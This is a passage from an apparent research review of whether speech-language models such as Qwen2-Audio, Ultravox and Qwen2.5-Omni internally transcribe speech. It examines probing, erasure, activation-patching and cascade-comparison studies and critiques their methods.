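This moved the answer in the intended direction in all 18 combinations tested. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry CREMA-D recordings that the model classified as angry rose from 37% to 100% at α = 2. Copying in the state from a recording with the opposite tone also shifted the answer as expected, while the same swap in the first layer had almost no effect.

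These edits show that the late state influences the answer, as expected so close to the output. They are weaker evidence that the model was close to using the tone without them. With a large enough α, the model also labelled some neutral recordings as angry, so the edit biases it towards an answer rather than improving its recognition of tone. The edits also don't change the audio positions, so they don't show how tone and decodable words interact there.

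### When the prompt contradicts the voice

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, tested models on prompts where the text conflicts with the speaker's tone. In their October study, a prompt might include the description "The speaker's emotion is angry" when the speaker sounds happy, followed by a question about the emotion and a warning that the description may not match the audio. Across six models, answers agreed with the false text 78% of the time on average, or 86% without the sarcasm items.

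Banerjee and colleagues studied Qwen2-Audio in more detail. The model identified the speaker's gender correctly 98.7% of the time when given no misleading claim, but when given a false claim, it almost always repeated it. A linear probe found gender with 100% accuracy in both the later encoder layers and the adapter's output. The researchers say that the model ignores the acoustic evidence, but "overrules" is more accurate, since the model uses that evidence when nothing contradicts it. They ran the probe only for gender, so it doesn't show that information about emotion is preserved equally well.

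When the audio states were multiplied by five, the model relied on the false text just as much, and its accuracy on ordinary items fell from 100% to 10%. Weakening the text worked better. The model described the speaker freely while each newly generated token was blocked from attending to the claim in layers 10 to 21.

| What the description named | Normal run | Claim blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
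| False emotion | 100% | 37.5% |
| True emotion | 0% | 50.0% |
| False gender | 100% | 43.3% |
| True gender | 0% | 56.7% |

The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the 37.5% runs from 21% to 57%. Still, accuracy on prompts with true claims rose slightly, so the block didn't simply damage the model.

In multiple-choice questions, blocking attention to the claim from the answer position alone had no effect, because the tokens in between already carried information from the claim. Blocking it from every position after the claim raised the share of answers that fitted the audio from 0% to 53% for emotion and from 7% to 72% for gender, but accuracy on prompts with true claims fell to 37% for emotion and 80% for gender. According to the abstract, however, the benefit appears only in free descriptions.

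In these tests, the text that overrides the voice is a written statement about the speaker, not the words in the recording. A model that has learned to rely on what users write might accept such a statement without transcribing anything. The study therefore doesn't show that latent transcription makes the model disregard tone. Testing that would require blocking the decodable words at the audio positions and checking whether the model then relies more on the voice.

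### Lost, unused or mixed with the words

The answer differs between models, and sometimes between two kinds of tone in the same model.

| Model | What happens to the sound |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | Kept, and mixed with the spelling signal in early layers. The model uses the voice to judge gender, but a false written claim usually overrules it. |
| Ultravox | Loudness kept, pitch weak from the first layer. Emotion answers seem to make little use of either. |
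| Qwen2.5-Omni | Kept, but only partly used. |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | Kept. Almost fully used for emotion in CREMA-D, and partly in the other tests. |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Kept. Partly used for emotion, and not at all for telling questions from statements. |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Question intonation kept and partly used. Emotion much weaker by the time it reaches the language model. |

Interleaved models, which provide the best evidence of latent transcription, are missing from the table because nobody appears to have run these acoustic tests on them. They probably lose more of the sound than the models in the table, and lose it earlier. In the models that Sternberg and colleagues study, two different sounds can become the same speech unit, and the language model then can't tell them apart.

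## Whether the model uses the text that can be decoded

A speech-language model can hold a speaker's tone in its hidden states and still answer without using it. The same could be true of the words. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes too.

### Why a decodable word may have no effect

A word that first becomes decodable in the last layer's states at audio positions cannot influence the answer. Each layer reads the states produced by the previous layer, so no other layer reads those of the last. They go only to the output layer, and the system ignores its predictions at audio positions.

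Ultravox may not use the text that can be decoded from it. Billa found that this text matched the transcript best at layer 31, which is the last or second-to-last layer. On news topics, a separate copy of the language model given the decoded text mostly reached the same answers as Ultravox, and Billa treats such agreement as a sign that the text causes Ultravox's predictions. But if layer 31 is the last layer, no later layer can use the text decoded there, so the agreement would have to come from earlier states that shape both the text and the answer.

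In other cases the model could use the information but doesn't. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied the text model BERT. From the states that BERT uses to predict words, a linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet when they removed the directions that predict phrase beginnings, BERT's word predictions were as accurate as before, at 94%. Removing the directions for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 90%. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions.

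### Erasing text from the hidden states

Billa tried the same kind of removal on text in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, using LEACE, as in the test with loudness and pitch. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers cannot predict a label from a set of states if, and only if, the states for every label have the same average. The method therefore makes the smallest edit that equalises the averages:

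> new state = state − Q · (state − average state)

Q picks out the directions in which the labels' averages differ. Suppose the states average (3, 1) when the speaker says "France", (1, 1) when the speaker says "Spain", and (2, 1) overall. Only the first number differs between the two words' averages. In this simple case, the edit sets the first number to 2 in every state, so (3.2, 1.5) becomes (2, 1.5).

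Billa erased three kinds of text information, each in a separate test:

- **First words.** Each recording gets a label for the word it starts with, and there are 159 labels.
- **Character sequences.** Each audio position gets the character that Billa's spelling probe predicts there, out of 49 symbols.
- **Character counts.** Each recording gets a list of how often each of 48 characters occurs in it.

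The nine layers and the random control were the same as in the acoustic test. Billa edited all nine at once so that the model couldn't recover the text from a layer left intact. The edits applied every time the model ran, including while it wrote its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and what Billa erased | News topic | Sentiment | Commonsense | Emotion | Sarcasm |
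| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultravox, nothing | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| Ultravox, first words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Ultravox, character sequences | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Ultravox, character counts | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 34.5 |
| Ultravox, random directions | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 18.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio, nothing | 80.6 | 83.0 | 63.6 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
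| Qwen2-Audio, first words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio, character sequences | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio, character counts | 20.1 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio, random directions | 74.0 | 79.5 | 51.0 | 19.1 | 50.0 |
| Uniform guessing | 25 | 50 | 20 | 14 | 50 |

Billa concludes that the directions that predict text are causally necessary for these tasks.

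### Why the accuracy is too low

The accuracy of 0% on 1,000 sentiment examples almost certainly means that the model stopped giving valid answers. Sentiment has two choices, so a model that had lost the words but could still answer would be right about half the time by guessing. It is also implausible that the model identified the right answer every time and gave the other one.

The same problem affects most of the partial results. Billa doesn't report how many answers were valid, but if valid answers are right at least as often as guesses, Ultravox gave a valid answer to at most 24% of the news items and at most 39% of the sentiment items after character counts were erased.

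One likely cause is that the erasure also damaged the model's handling of written text. To choose "sport" from a list of topics, a model has to read the instructions and then write the word. If it represents spoken and written words in a similar format, as latent transcription implies, erasing the directions for spoken words everywhere would impair both steps. The erasure would therefore do the most damage in models with the strongest latent transcription, whether or not they use the transcription to answer.

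Billa ran into a version of this problem. The average state in the LEACE formula came from audio positions and didn't suit the text that the model generates, and applying it made the model collapse. Billa therefore left the average out, so the edit became

> new state = state − Q · state

In the example above, the first number now becomes 0 instead of 2. "France" and "Spain" are still indistinguishable, but every state has moved further from the values the later layers normally receive, so this is no longer the smallest edit that removes the difference between them.

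The random control doesn't rule out general damage to the model's language ability. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a text-only model. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. So a model with no audio input shows the same contrast between linguistic and random directions. The control is also mild. Hidden states in these models have about 4,096 dimensions, so erasing 159 random directions removes about 4% of a state's squared length on average. Erasing the directions for first words could remove much more.

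It is also unclear what the erasers removed. A recording's first word gives little information about the rest of it. If Billa fitted the eraser to the same 1,000 recordings as the probes, each of the 159 labels had only about six recordings, and the averages for each label would also differ in topic and voice. The character labels for Ultravox came from a probe that recovered at most 20% of the characters at any layer for which Billa gives scores. Billa uses this low recovery rate to explain why erasing character sequences did less harm in Ultravox than in Qwen2-Audio. But the erasure still cut Ultravox's accuracy on news from 82.9% to 9.0%, which is hard to attribute to the loss of spelling that the probe could barely recover.

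The results that stay above chance are more useful. After character sequences were erased, Ultravox still scored 63.8% on sentiment and 44.9% on commonsense questions, so it was evidently still answering many of them. Its accuracy fell by 22 and 26 percentage points, compared with 2 and 12 when random directions were erased. This is some evidence that the erased directions matter, but not that they matter because they spell out the words.

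A better experiment would erase only at the audio positions, leaving the instructions and the answer intact. It would also compare the model's probabilities for the permitted answers instead of using the text the model writes, so that a model with no information would score at chance.

Elazar and colleagues also used a control that would help here. After erasing a property, they supplied it explicitly, retrained the later part of the model and checked whether performance recovered. For speech, one could put the written transcript in the prompt. If the model still scored 0% after the erasure, even with the transcript, the erasure would have damaged more than the model's access to the spoken words.

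### Copying and deleting states in Qwen3-Omni

Fan and colleagues restored information instead of removing it. They used ten recordings for which Qwen3-Omni answered a question correctly, but wrongly when they set the sound features to zero. They then used activation patching to copy the states at the audio positions from the normal run into the zeroed run, one band of layers at a time.

| Layers copied | Correct answers restored | Share of the lost score recovered |
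| --- | --- | --- |
| Early (first 35%) | 10 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Middle (35% to 80%) | 9 of 10 | 89.1% |
| Late (last 20%) | 0 of 10 | 4.8% |

The model clearly uses the information at the audio positions. Copying the middle layers leaves the early layers as they were in the zeroed run, so the information needed for the answer must be able to pass from the audio positions to the written question in the middle layers or later. Changing the audio positions in the last fifth of the model makes almost no difference, so any word that is decodable only there, such as "Kennedy" in one of the paper's examples, probably plays little part in the answer.

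The patching result doesn't show that the model uses a transcript, because patching copies everything in the states at once, including the words, the voice, any background noise and whatever the model has inferred. The same procedure could restore the answer "lion" for a recording of a roar, which has no words to transcribe. Non-speech sounds outnumber speech in the main set of 140 recordings, and Fan and colleagues don't say how many of the ten contain speech.

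They also found that copying the middle layers at the text positions, instead of the audio positions, restored nine of the ten answers. By those layers, the text positions already held enough information from the recording. Copying fewer positions could connect these results to decoding. In the Kennedy recording, "assassination" can be decoded at 5 of the 34 audio positions. If copying those five restored the answer and copying five others didn't, this would be good evidence that the decodable positions matter for the answer.

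The researchers also deleted one layer at a time, passing its input through as its output, and measured accuracy on 40 recordings. Deleting the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points. Deleting an interior layer never lowered it by more than 10 points, or four recordings, and the average effect in each band was within one point of zero. In the Kennedy recording, "assassination" still appeared at the audio positions unless they deleted one of the first two layers.

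Fan and colleagues conclude that the model processes the sound in the entry layers and that retrieving the answer is spread across the interior layers. The second conclusion seems right, at least in that no single interior layer is indispensable. The first needs another control, because the first layer also processes the written question and the options, so deleting it might harm performance on a typed question just as much. Deleting one layer also cannot show whether transcription as a whole is necessary, since neighbouring layers may do similar work.

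### The route from the recording to the answer

Two other studies trace how information gets from the audio positions to the answer. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, tested five models, including Qwen2-Audio, DeSTA2 and Voxtral. They replaced each recording with silence, then restored the normal states at the text positions and measured

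> recovery = (P_restored − P_silence) / (P_normal − P_silence)

where P is the probability of the right answer. A recovery near 1 at some layer means that the text positions already hold what the model needs from the recording. A recovery near 0 means that later layers still have to fetch it from the audio positions.

In the two DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15 for most questions. It rose earlier in Voxtral. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero until about layer 18 and then rose sharply. Billa's logit lens begins to decode transcript words from Qwen2-Audio at about the same depth, so these words appear early enough that the model could use them. But the questions were about the speaker's gender, emotion or language, or about which animal was making a sound, and the transfer could happen at a different depth for questions about what someone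 said.

When Chen and colleagues restored one text position at a time, the last position before the answer, which they call an information bottleneck, had the largest effect. The test partly guarantees this result, because the model computes the answer from the final state at this position, so restoring that state must restore the answer. The words naming the options also had an effect in the middle layers of some models. This finding is more informative, because it suggests that reading an option such as "female" prompts the model to search the recording for matching information.

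Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, prevented one group of positions from attending to another, five layers at a time, in four models, including Qwen3-Omni. In speech transcription, blocking the answer's direct access to the audio generally did the most harm. When the models answered questions about a recording, blocking the prompt's access to the audio, or the answer's access to the prompt, usually did more harm than blocking that direct access. The prompt's access to the audio tended to matter in earlier layers, and the answer's access to the prompt in later ones.

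A model seems to attend back to the audio for each word when it writes a transcript, but to rely more on information already gathered in the question's tokens when it answers a question. We can't tell from either route whether the model retrieves words or sounds. The difference still matters for oversight, because if a developer asks a voice model for a transcript after it has answered, the transcript may depend on a different route from the one that produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues caution that blocking some connections strengthens the others, so a small effect doesn't prove that the blocked route carries no information.

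They also joined pairs of recordings end to end. For audiobook sentences, the word error rate rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the models could still transcribe both sentences in order. For pairs of spoken commands, they asked the models which words occurred and in which order or position. Three of the four models dropped from at least 95% accuracy on single commands to between 41% and 56% on pairs. The fourth, Qwen3-Omni, scored 89% on pairs.

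An accurate internal transcript would make these questions easy, because it would list both words in order. In the three weaker models, linear probes identified each command from the prompt's hidden states with 81% to 87% accuracy. If the errors are independent, both commands could be decoded about 65% to 75% of the time. The models therefore seem not to use words that can be decoded from their hidden states. However, the researchers tested transcription on full sentences, not on pairs of commands, so poor recognition of isolated words could explain part of the drop.

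### Spoken and written versions of a sentence

If a model turns speech into internal text, it should process spoken and written sentences with much the same internal mechanisms. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compares how Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox process the two. Each example gives the model a spoken sentence and a written one that differ in a single fact, such as whether a band dissolved two or three years later, and the model has to choose between them.

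The researchers first looked for the components that matter for each kind of input. They estimated how much each attention head and neuron influences the answer when the fact changes, and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the effect. They call each set a circuit. This required 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

At the positions of the sentence itself, the circuits for speech and text in Qwen2-Audio barely overlapped, scoring about 0.01 on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. In Ultravox, the score was over 0.40. At the positions of the question, the overlap was 0.54 to 0.68 across the two models, and it was higher still where the answer begins. Replacing either circuit with the other at the sentence's positions reduced performance almost to the level of guessing, but doing so at later positions did little harm.

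This counts against the simplest version of latent transcription, in which the audio positions soon become equivalent to typed words and the model treats them the same way from then on. It doesn't exclude a looser version, because speech needs more processing than text and spreads each word over more positions, so the circuits would differ somewhat even if the result were a transcript.

Cho and colleagues then disabled each circuit by replacing its activity with an average, but only at the positions of the spoken or written sentence. The table shows how often the model's choice matched the recording.

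| Model and type of fact | Intact | Text circuit disabled | Speech circuit disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio, adjective | 33% | 82% | 13% |
| Qwen2-Audio, negation | 40% | 67% | 45% |
| Qwen2-Audio, number | 44% | 85% | 13% |
| Qwen2-Audio, length of time | 37% | 79% | 16% |
| Ultravox, adjective | 37% | 92% | 4% |
| Ultravox, negation | 22% | 81% | 6% |
| Ultravox, number | 18% | 95% | 0% |
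| Ultravox, length of time | 36% | 93% | 1% |

This avoids the main problems with Billa's erasure. The edits don't change the question or the answer, and the model must pick one of two options, so a broken model would score about 50%. With its speech circuit disabled, Ultravox followed the written sentence almost every time, so it could still read and answer, but the spoken fact had lost nearly all its influence. The exception is negation in Qwen2-Audio, where disabling the speech circuit didn't reduce the recording's influence.

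Disabling the text circuit makes the model follow the recording, and the researchers conclude from this that the circuit suppresses the audio. But the same result would occur if the text and audio only competed to determine the answer, because removing the written fact leaves the recording as the only evidence.

These results show that both models use particular facts from speech, which is closer to using a transcript than anything the patching of Qwen3-Omni showed. But Cho and colleagues chose the components for their effect on the answer and didn't check what the states decode to. Applying the logit lens before and after disabling the speech circuit would show whether the spoken word disappears from the readout when it stops influencing the answer.

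In another test, they copied the audio states from a late layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This back-patching raised the share of answers that matched the recording from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox, averaged over eight languages. When the speech and the writing agreed, accuracy hardly changed. In Qwen2-Audio, copying from the last layer into one of the first few usually worked best.

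The late audio states therefore contain something the model can use, though they normally come too late to have much effect. This may be the decodable words, since Billa found most of them in the same layers. But back-patching may instead work because the model attends more to the copied states. Back-patching only the directions that decode to the spoken word would help distinguish these explanations.

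*Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (2026) describes models that learn a new fact through text and then give the updated answer to typed questions but not spoken ones. If spoken questions produced the same internal states as typed ones, the update should work for both. The failures could occur because the model retrieves the fact differently for speech, or because its latent transcription is too inaccurate to retrieve it.

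### Swapping one decoded word for another

The most direct test of whether the model uses the decoded text would be to change a single word of it. For the spoken prompt "The capital of France is", one could shift the states in the word span of "France" towards "Spain", with the same kind of edit that Wu and colleagues used to turn a dog into a frog. The edit uses rows of the output layer, so it follows the direction that the logit lens reads. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Madrid", and edits of the same size towards unrelated words don't produce "Madrid", the model can evidently use the word in the form that the logit lens decodes. The test requires a specific new answer, so a model that the edit has merely broken can't pass it. No one appears to have published this test for spoken words.

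Even a successful swap would leave some doubt about whether the model normally uses the decodable word, because the researcher supplies the replacement. The model might respond to "Spain" in this format but normally get "France" from other directions in the state. Removing only the direction for "France", while leaving everything else about the spoken word in place, would help test this. If the model still answered "Paris", it didn't need the decodable word to answer.

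*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) divides hidden states in this way, but for emotion. The researchers swapped either the part of the state that aligns with the model's own readout or information about emotion outside that part. Swapping the first changed the model's answers, while swapping the second had much less effect, even though a classifier could decode emotion from it. In Qwen2-Audio, the information outside the readout had the most effect in the middle layers. If words behave similarly, a logit lens could miss some of the information the model uses in those layers.

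Interleaved models would be the best models for trying a word swap, since their decodable words are the hardest to attribute to transcription training. Sternberg and colleagues haven't intervened on these words, and they don't know which heads or layers compute them. In the closest experiment, Modica and colleagues restored the states for a spoken subject such as "Italy" in SPIRIT LM and found a weak, diffuse effect on the answer. They didn't decode the restored states. Doing so would show whether the positions with the most effect are also the ones where "Italy" is readable.

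## Whether speech models answer like a recogniser followed by a language model

Researchers can also look for an internal transcript by comparing a speech-language model's answers with those of a cascade, which is a speech recogniser followed by a language model. If the speech-language model turns speech into words and works from those, it should get the same questions right and wrong as the cascade. Billa called this the cascade equivalence hypothesis and tested it on Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

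### What the hypothesis predicts

The hypothesis covers tasks for which the transcript contains everything needed. Billa writes this condition as

> I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

where A is the audio, Y the correct answer and T the transcript. The left side measures how much the audio still tells you about the correct answer once you have read the transcript. For "What is the capital of France?" it is zero, since a reader can answer as well as a listener. For "Is the speaker angry?" it could be large. Billa counts news topics, sentiment and commonsense questions as tasks where the transcript is enough, and emotion and sarcasm in television dialogue as tasks where it isn't.

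Billa argues that when the transcript is enough to find the right answer, any model that recovers it must give the same answers as a cascade. That doesn't quite follow, because two language models can make different mistakes on the same transcript. For a fair comparison, the cascade therefore needs the same language model, or backbone, as the speech model. Ultravox contains Llama-3.1-8B, so if it disagrees with a cascade built on Qwen2.5-7B, the cause could be how Ultravox handles audio or that Llama and Qwen reason differently. A matched-backbone cascade for Ultravox feeds Whisper's transcripts to Llama-3.1-8B.

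### How often the answers agree

Billa measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, as in the test of Ultravox's decoded text. Suppose two systems each label 80 of 100 film reviews positive, and they give the same label to 84. If they labelled independently, they would agree on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, so the systems achieve half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

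Ultravox and its matched cascade agree with a kappa of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. Qwen2-Audio's kappa ranges from 0.54 on sentiment to 0.85 on news. For comparison, two cascades with the same language model but different sizes of Whisper agree with a kappa of 0.93 to 0.98.

The choice of language model makes a large difference for Ultravox:

| Model and task | Kappa with a Qwen2.5-7B cascade | Kappa with the matched cascade |
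| --- | --- | --- |
| Ultravox, commonsense | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Ultravox, emotion | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Ultravox, sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-Audio, sentiment | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2-Audio, emotion | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2-Audio, sarcasm | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio processes speech differently from a cascade. I doubt the table can show that, because matching the language model should raise agreement, and here it lowers agreement or leaves it unchanged. More likely, the language models are poorly matched, since Billa's cascade may use the wrong version of Qwen and Alibaba probably trained Qwen2-Audio's language model further. Ultravox's developers did not change Llama's weights, so its comparison is much cleaner.

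### Shared mistakes

When Ultravox and its matched cascade both get a news topic wrong, they give the same wrong answer 96% of the time. When both are wrong, they also give the same answer 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 68% of the time on emotion. Picking at random among the wrong options would produce the same answer 33%, 25% and 17% of the time, respectively.

The transcript was correct in 81% of the shared news errors, so most of them have little to do with speech recognition. For example, both systems filed the correctly transcribed headline "Cisco & Microsoft Partner for CRM" under business instead of science and technology. Llama would probably misfile the typed headline as well.

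Other shared errors start with a misrecognised word. One commonsense question puts a "mountie" at a subway and expects the answer "Toronto". The recogniser transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", removing the clue to Canada, and both systems answered New York. Billa attributes both answers to the same recognition error, but New York is also the obvious answer for a system that recognises only "subway". Ultravox may have misrecognised "mountie" in some other way, or recognised it and not used it.

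Random guessing is also too low a baseline for judging overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on written questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. The figure was 97% for a Llama model that accepts images and a related text-only Llama model. A 96% overlap is therefore about what one might expect from two systems that share a language model, however they process the audio.

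Two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different methods but always return the same result. They argue that making similar errors is necessary, but not sufficient, for two systems to share a strategy.

A more specific reason for caution applies to Ultravox, which is trained to match the text model's output. This is close to training it to agree with a cascade, and any internal process that gives Llama the right meaning would meet that objective. The kappa of 0.93 shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the model forms a transcript internally.

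### Emotion and sarcasm

A model that uses the voice should agree less with a cascade on emotion and sarcasm, and all the models do. But a model can also disagree with a cascade because both are guessing. Qwen2-Audio has a kappa of 0.05 on sarcasm, but its accuracy is 52.8% on a two-way choice, which is close to chance. On emotion, the cascade with Qwen2.5-7B is right 51.8% of the time from the transcript alone, against 39.8% for Ultravox, 43.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 30.2% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Only Gemini clearly gains from the sound, and only on sarcasm (68.1% against the cascade's 60.0%), though it too has a different language model from the cascade.

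The recordings differ too. Only the emotion and sarcasm tasks use natural speech, so part of the drop in agreement could come from the kind of speech. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, show how large that effect can be. They asked 126 questions that a recording didn't answer and allowed the systems to say so. With synthetic speech, a cascade invented an answer 11.1% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 78.6%. When people read the same passages aloud, the figures were 65.9% and 72.2%. The same two systems look entirely different on one set of recordings and much alike on the other. (Their language models weren't matched, so this is a warning about test recordings and not a measurement of equivalence.)

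The LISTEN benchmark, by Chen and colleagues, tests reliance on wording more directly. Its bland sentences in emotional voices are one of four conditions. These are the results for the five models that accept audio:

| Condition | Transcript only | Recording only | Always naming the commonest emotion in the recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bland words, emotional voice | 81–97% | 17–35% | 16.9% |
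| Words and voice agree | 31–39% | 31–42% | 26.5% |
| Sarcasm | 31–35% | 36–39% | 39.0% |
| Laughs and sighs without words | not applicable | 16–23% | 32.6% |

The first two columns are comparable only when the words and the voice express the same emotion. For bland sentences, the correct answer from the transcript is always "neutral", and for sarcastic ones it is the emotion the words literally express.

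Chen and colleagues conclude that the models "transcribe" more than they listen. The best support for this is that Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when they added the written transcript to recordings of neutral sentences, perhaps because the model gave the words more weight than the sound of the voice.

But the same benchmark contains evidence that these models are not plain cascades. The bland sentences have the same words in every emotion, so a cascade could only guess. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0% on them, while random answers with its own mix of labels would be right 10.9% of the time, so it must be getting something from the voice. The models also do badly on wordless recordings of laughs and sighs. This weakens the conclusion that words override the voice, because removing the words should then help. Much of the problem may be that the models are poor at recognising emotion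 in sound at all.

*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a conflict between voice and words hurts models' performance more when they hear the recording than when they read the transcript. If the models ignored the voice, hearing the recording would not make the drop larger.

Newer models still rely heavily on wording. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) covers eight of them, including Gemini 3.8. It reports that a frustrated voice with neutral wording shifted results on a test of tone by at most 3.4 percentage points, even in the recordings with the greatest vocal contrast. The voice shifted them by up to 10.2 points when the wording was also frustrated.

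### Background noise

Billa also mixed the recordings with the babble of several other speakers. At the highest noise level, with the babble as loud as the speaker, the Qwen2.5-7B cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points on the tasks where the transcript is enough. The speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. On sentiment, Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind.

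This is useful to anyone choosing a system, but it is weak evidence of whether a model produces an internal transcript. A model could transcribe internally but do it less accurately than Whisper in a noisy room.

Cascades do not always do better in noise, either. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni against cascades of Whisper and Qwen2.5 on commands for home assistants. On one set of smart-home commands, the larger Qwen2.5-Omni model chose the right function and settings 90.2% of the time in quiet recordings, against 89.7% for the cascade. At the worst noise level, it was right 55.3% of the time, against 44.8% for the cascade.

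In one noisy recording, a speaker says "Heat down". Whisper transcribes this as "Feet down", and the cascade tries to deactivate the feet, while Qwen2.5-Omni turns down the heat. This would be difficult for a model that relied on a single internal transcript containing "feet", but a model that kept "heat" among several candidates could use the context to choose it. Using context this way may also make a model less exact. When a speaker asked for rap music, the cascade got it right, but Qwen2.5-Omni chose rock.

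Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on the tasks using only typed commands, leaving the speech encoder and adapter unchanged. On one of the sets, the larger model handled 99.3% of clean spoken commands correctly, compared with 100% of typed ones. What it learned from text carried over to speech almost completely, which is hard to explain unless the model converts spoken and typed commands into a common form internally.

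### The same question, typed and spoken

A model can represent speech and text in a common form and still answer spoken and typed questions differently. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues report in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* that language models adapted to speech consistently do worse on language understanding than their text versions, and even than cascades, in which a recogniser passes its transcript to a language model. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, looked for the point inside the model where the processing of typed and spoken questions starts to differ.

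They used SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of a multiple-choice knowledge test, and four reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Here are Qwen2.5-Omni's scores:

| Input | SpeechMMLU | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typed question | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| Spoken question | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cascade | 59.2% | 67.4% |

The cascade beats direct speech by 7.5 points on BBH. If Qwen2.5-Omni had an internal transcript as good as the recogniser's and used it as well as typed text, the cascade should have had no advantage. The cascade loses by 11 points on SpeechMMLU. Recognition errors probably don't explain that loss, because Whisper got only about 3% of words wrong in a sample of these questions. The cascade also changes the format of the question the language model receives, and Hsu and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects.

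Comparing individual answers is more informative than comparing averages. In another run on 1,000 BBH questions, Qwen2.5-Omni got 508 right in both typed and spoken form, 152 wrong in both, 233 right only when typed, and 107 right only when spoken. Geirhos and colleagues use a version of kappa that compares only whether each answer is right, which is about 0.24 for these counts. The same network answered both forms, so a difference in backbones can't explain the disagreement. If the model formed an accurate internal transcript and used it just like typed text, kappa would be close to 1.

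### Similar states in the middle layers

To compare the hidden states, Hsu and colleagues first match the audio positions to the typed tokens in order and average the positions that belong to one token. They then use centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each version of the question, it makes a table of how similar every token's state is to every other token's state, and then it compares the two tables:

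> CKA = similarity of the two centred tables / (size of one × size of the other)

The score rises if "France" resembles "Spain" more than it resembles "is" in both versions. A score of 1 means the tables match up to scale. CKA does not measure whether the spoken and typed states for "France" point the same way. If every spoken state were the typed state rotated by 90 degrees, CKA would still be 1, but the output layer would produce quite different outputs from the two. High CKA is therefore compatible with latent transcription, but it is not evidence that any word can be decoded.

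In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, another speech-language model, similarity is low in the early layers and rises in the middle ones. The rise is larger than when the researchers shuffle the text positions. A check that compared whole questions instead of matching tokens was less convincing, since only Qwen2.5-Omni on SpeechMMLU fully passed it.

Hsu and colleagues then use the logit lens to read the answer at each layer, at the position just before the model replies. They define the margin as the probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong one. For the 233 questions that Qwen2.5-Omni got right only when typed, the typed version's margin in the last six layers is larger by 0.14 on average. For the 107 it got right only when spoken, the spoken version's margin is larger by 0.23.

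The paper concludes that aligned states don't guarantee the same answers, which seems right. It is less certain that the difference starts in the late layers. The paper sorts the questions by the final answer, so some difference near the end was to be expected, and the logit lens may not detect an answer already forming in earlier layers.

Qwen2-Audio shows little alignment in any layer, and on SpeechMMLU it scores 43 points lower with speech than with text. This fits its fragmentary decoded text and the nearly separate circuits that Cho and colleagues found for its spoken and written sentences. Its gap on BBH is only 2.2 points, but its accuracy with text had little room to fall. In a smaller sample of questions with two possible answers, it answered less than half correctly from text.

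### Sharpening the attention to speech

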